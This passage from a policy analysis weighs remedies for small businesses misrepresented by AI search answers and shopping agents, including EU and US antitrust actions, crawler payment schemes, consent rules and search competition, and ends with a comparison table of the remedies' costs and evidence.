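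The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, has produced faster results on other parts of search. In its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), dated 23 July, the European Commission found that Google ranks its own services, including those for shopping, flights and trains, more favourably than rivals' services. Kelkoo cited the resulting €460 million fine in its damages claim. The decision orders changes to nine services, but its finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

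Small hotels and shops could benefit if other booking and comparison sites become easier to find. But the order doesn't require Google to get these businesses' details right, and a hotel that joins two more booking sites has two more sets of prices to update.

### Publishers' lawsuits in the United States

US publishers have so far failed to win similar changes in court. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, argued that Google used its search monopoly to make publishers supply content for AI without payment. According to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*, Penske accused Google of coercive reciprocal dealing (making visits from search depend on supplying AI content), unlawful tying (making access to one product depend on accepting another) and illegally maintaining its monopoly.

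On 30 September 2026 a federal judge dismissed Penske Media's suit against Google over AI search summaries (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). The judge also dismissed a case by Chegg, an education technology company (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*). The judge acknowledged that publishers had been harmed. Montti (2026, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*) sees a gap between concern about monopoly power and what federal law covers.

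The plaintiffs closest to small producers had lost six months earlier. They owned local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi and hoped to represent other publishers in a class action. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Amit Mehta found they lacked standing and had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news.

A bakery would have an even harder case. Antitrust law protects competition, and a wrong closing time usually just sends a customer from one bakery to another. Even if Penske had won, a payment or a better opt-out would not have revealed an error to the baker or corrected it.

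### Paying for content

Payment schemes are meant to replace the income websites lose when people stop visiting. An engine's operator might buy a licence, pay each time the engine reads a page, or share revenue with the sites it cites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes two working examples. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles roughly a sixth of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default and introduced a system for charging them. Perplexity shares revenue with publishers.

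Charging crawlers for each visit could harm a bakery. Suppose an engine reads the bakery's page every day and pays 1 cent each time, so the bakery earns $3.65 a year. If the engine saves money by reading the page only once a month, the bakery earns 12 cents a year and the engine may show customers outdated prices for weeks. The bakery should want engines to read its page for free, as often as possible.

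Blocking by default carries a similar risk. A bakery whose website runs through Cloudflare may be withholding its correct hours from some engines without knowing it, and those engines may then rely on the food blog.

Publishers have a stronger case for payment. According to a figure cited by Bandara and colleagues, in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler read 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. At that rate, a news site gets almost nothing in return for its articles.

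Licences are also of little use to a bakery, because copyright generally doesn't protect facts such as opening hours. Agarwal and Sen add that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences while small ones lack the bargaining power, which could concentrate money and visibility among firms that already have plenty. They also warn that answers may get worse if many good publishers withhold their content. If the local newspaper withdraws its up-to-date restaurant guide and the old food blog stays, answers about the bakery could become less accurate without the baker having any say.

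If revenue were shared with cited sources, a blogger would be paid for a review that gives the wrong price for a bakery's product, while the bakery would have to deal with the customers who believed it. A scheme could pay more for recently confirmed facts, but existing schemes mainly compensate publishers for lost visits. They do not reduce the costs of monitoring, correction or customer handling for the businesses described on those publishers' pages.

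### Consent before an agent lists or sells

Requiring consent can help a shop more when an AI agent lists its products or places orders. A shop that Amazon's "Buy for Me" listed without asking had to discover the listing before it could object. A rule like California's for food delivery would make the agent's operator ask first. The owner would not have to watch for unwanted listings and would have fewer unexpected orders to cancel.

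A consent rule can also reduce a shop's sales. Suppose agents place 100 orders a year with a small stationery shop, and ten are for sold-out goods. Sorting out those ten takes 20 minutes each, which costs about $77 at $23 an hour. The other 90 orders earn $12 each. If half come from people who would not otherwise have bought, the shop gains $540. An owner who overlooks an email asking for consent would save the $77 but lose the $540. The result changes if cancelled orders drive away regular customers or bring bad reviews, as some restaurants found with delivery apps.

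It may therefore be better to require permission for only some actions. An agent could place an ordinary order on the shop's own website without permission, as its customer could, but would need permission to display the shop's goods in the operator's own catalogue. The agent should also check stock and price just before ordering. This would prevent many of the sold-out orders without removing shops whose owners never answered an email.

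Bandara and colleagues propose something similar for the whole web. Agents would have the same access as the people they act for, but would identify themselves and state their purpose. Websites would publish their conditions in a file called agents.txt, which could allow some uses and forbid others. For example, a shop might let agents read prices but not place orders. The proposal is untested. Few shopkeepers could write such a file, so shop software would have to offer it as a simple setting.

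When an agent's operator asks a shop for consent, the two can also agree on who pays for mistakes. The shop in the earlier example lost $8 when an agent described an acrylic scarf as wool. A contract could make the operator pay for returns caused by its agent's descriptions. A small shop will probably have to accept the operator's standard terms, so a trade association or a regulator would have to insist on that clause. Requiring consent for orders would still not stop an engine from describing the scarf wrongly to someone who never buys it.

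### More engines to choose from

Competition could give engines a reason to be accurate, because customers who notice an error could switch. In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open its Android phone system to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily search records, including the searcher's approximate region, for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026).

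Google argued for a filter that would have removed over 90% of unique queries from the data, but it lost. This probably matters more for small firms than for large ones, because millions of people search for a supermarket chain, while a question about one village bakery may be rare enough for the filter to remove. Search data can help a rival to Google learn which page people choose after such a question, but it doesn't contain a verified closing time for the bakery.

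The UK regulator also consulted on choice screens, which ask people to pick a search service. Which? (2026) supported including a broad range of services on them. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that the UK proposals as a whole would do little to give competitors the data and distribution they need.

If more engines succeeded, businesses would have more places to check. Suppose one engine answers 90% of customers' questions. Testing ten questions 14 times each on that engine takes 140 queries, or 4 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. If six engines have equal shares, five cover only 83% of customers' questions, so a business owner has to check all six to reach 90%. That takes 840 queries, or 28 hours. The owner may also have to send a correction to six companies instead of one.

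Each engine's error would mislead fewer people, though. If all the engines are equally accurate, the expected number of misled customers stays the same, but a single mistake is less likely to reach nearly everyone. This gives some protection to a bakery that one false report of closure could ruin, but less if the engines all rely on the same outdated blog.

More competition among AI engines lowers a firm's costs only if it reduces errors enough to offset the extra checking. Competition gives engine providers little reason to fix errors that customers never notice. A shared format for business facts and corrections would reduce the extra work.

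### The remedies compared

No published study seems to have measured how any of these remedies changes a small firm's costs, so the last column describes the best indirect evidence.

| Remedy | Monitoring | Correction | Customer handling | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine checks answers against sources | Lower | Lower | Lower | Engine | Moderate; AI checkers work in audits, but not yet tested on shop details |
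| Priority for facts the firm has confirmed | Lower | Lower | Lower | Firm and engine | Weak; Google does some of this |
| Alerts to owners | Much lower | Slightly lower | Lower | Engine | None yet |
| Monitoring by trade associations | Lower | Lower | Slightly lower | Members | Weak; only the price of queries is known |
| Automated calls to firms | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Lower, minus time on calls | Engine and firm | None on costs or sales |
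| Free complaints with a deadline and a human reply | No change | Much lower | Lower after a complaint | Engine | Moderate; experience with credit reports |
| Stored copies of answers | Slightly lower | Lower | Lower if the engine notifies customers | Engine | None yet |
| Engines' current report forms | No change | Slightly lower | Little change | Mostly the firm | Weak; a few cases |
| EU notices and data protection rights | No change | Lower for illegal content or personal data | Little change | Firm and engine | Weak for business facts |
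| Liability for false answers | No change if the duty starts with a complaint | Lower for serious accusations | Lower for serious accusations | Firm first, then the loser | Moderate; German injunctions |
| Specific warnings to customers | No change | No change | Possibly lower | Engine | Weak; few experiments, none on local search |
| Opt-outs from AI answers | No change | Rarely lower | Possibly higher | Firm, through lost visibility | Weak; UK rule is new |
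| UK fair-ranking rule | Slightly lower | No change | No change | Google | None yet |
| EU investigation and US publisher suits | No change | No change | No change | Publishers, regulators and Google | US suits dismissed; EU case open |
| Payment for content | No change | No change | No change | Engine | Moderate for lost visits, none for accuracy |
| Consent before an agent lists or sells | Lower | Lower | Lower for unwanted orders | Agent's operator | Weak; delivery apps |
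| More competing engines | Higher | Higher | Uncertain | Mostly the firm | Mixed; economic models |
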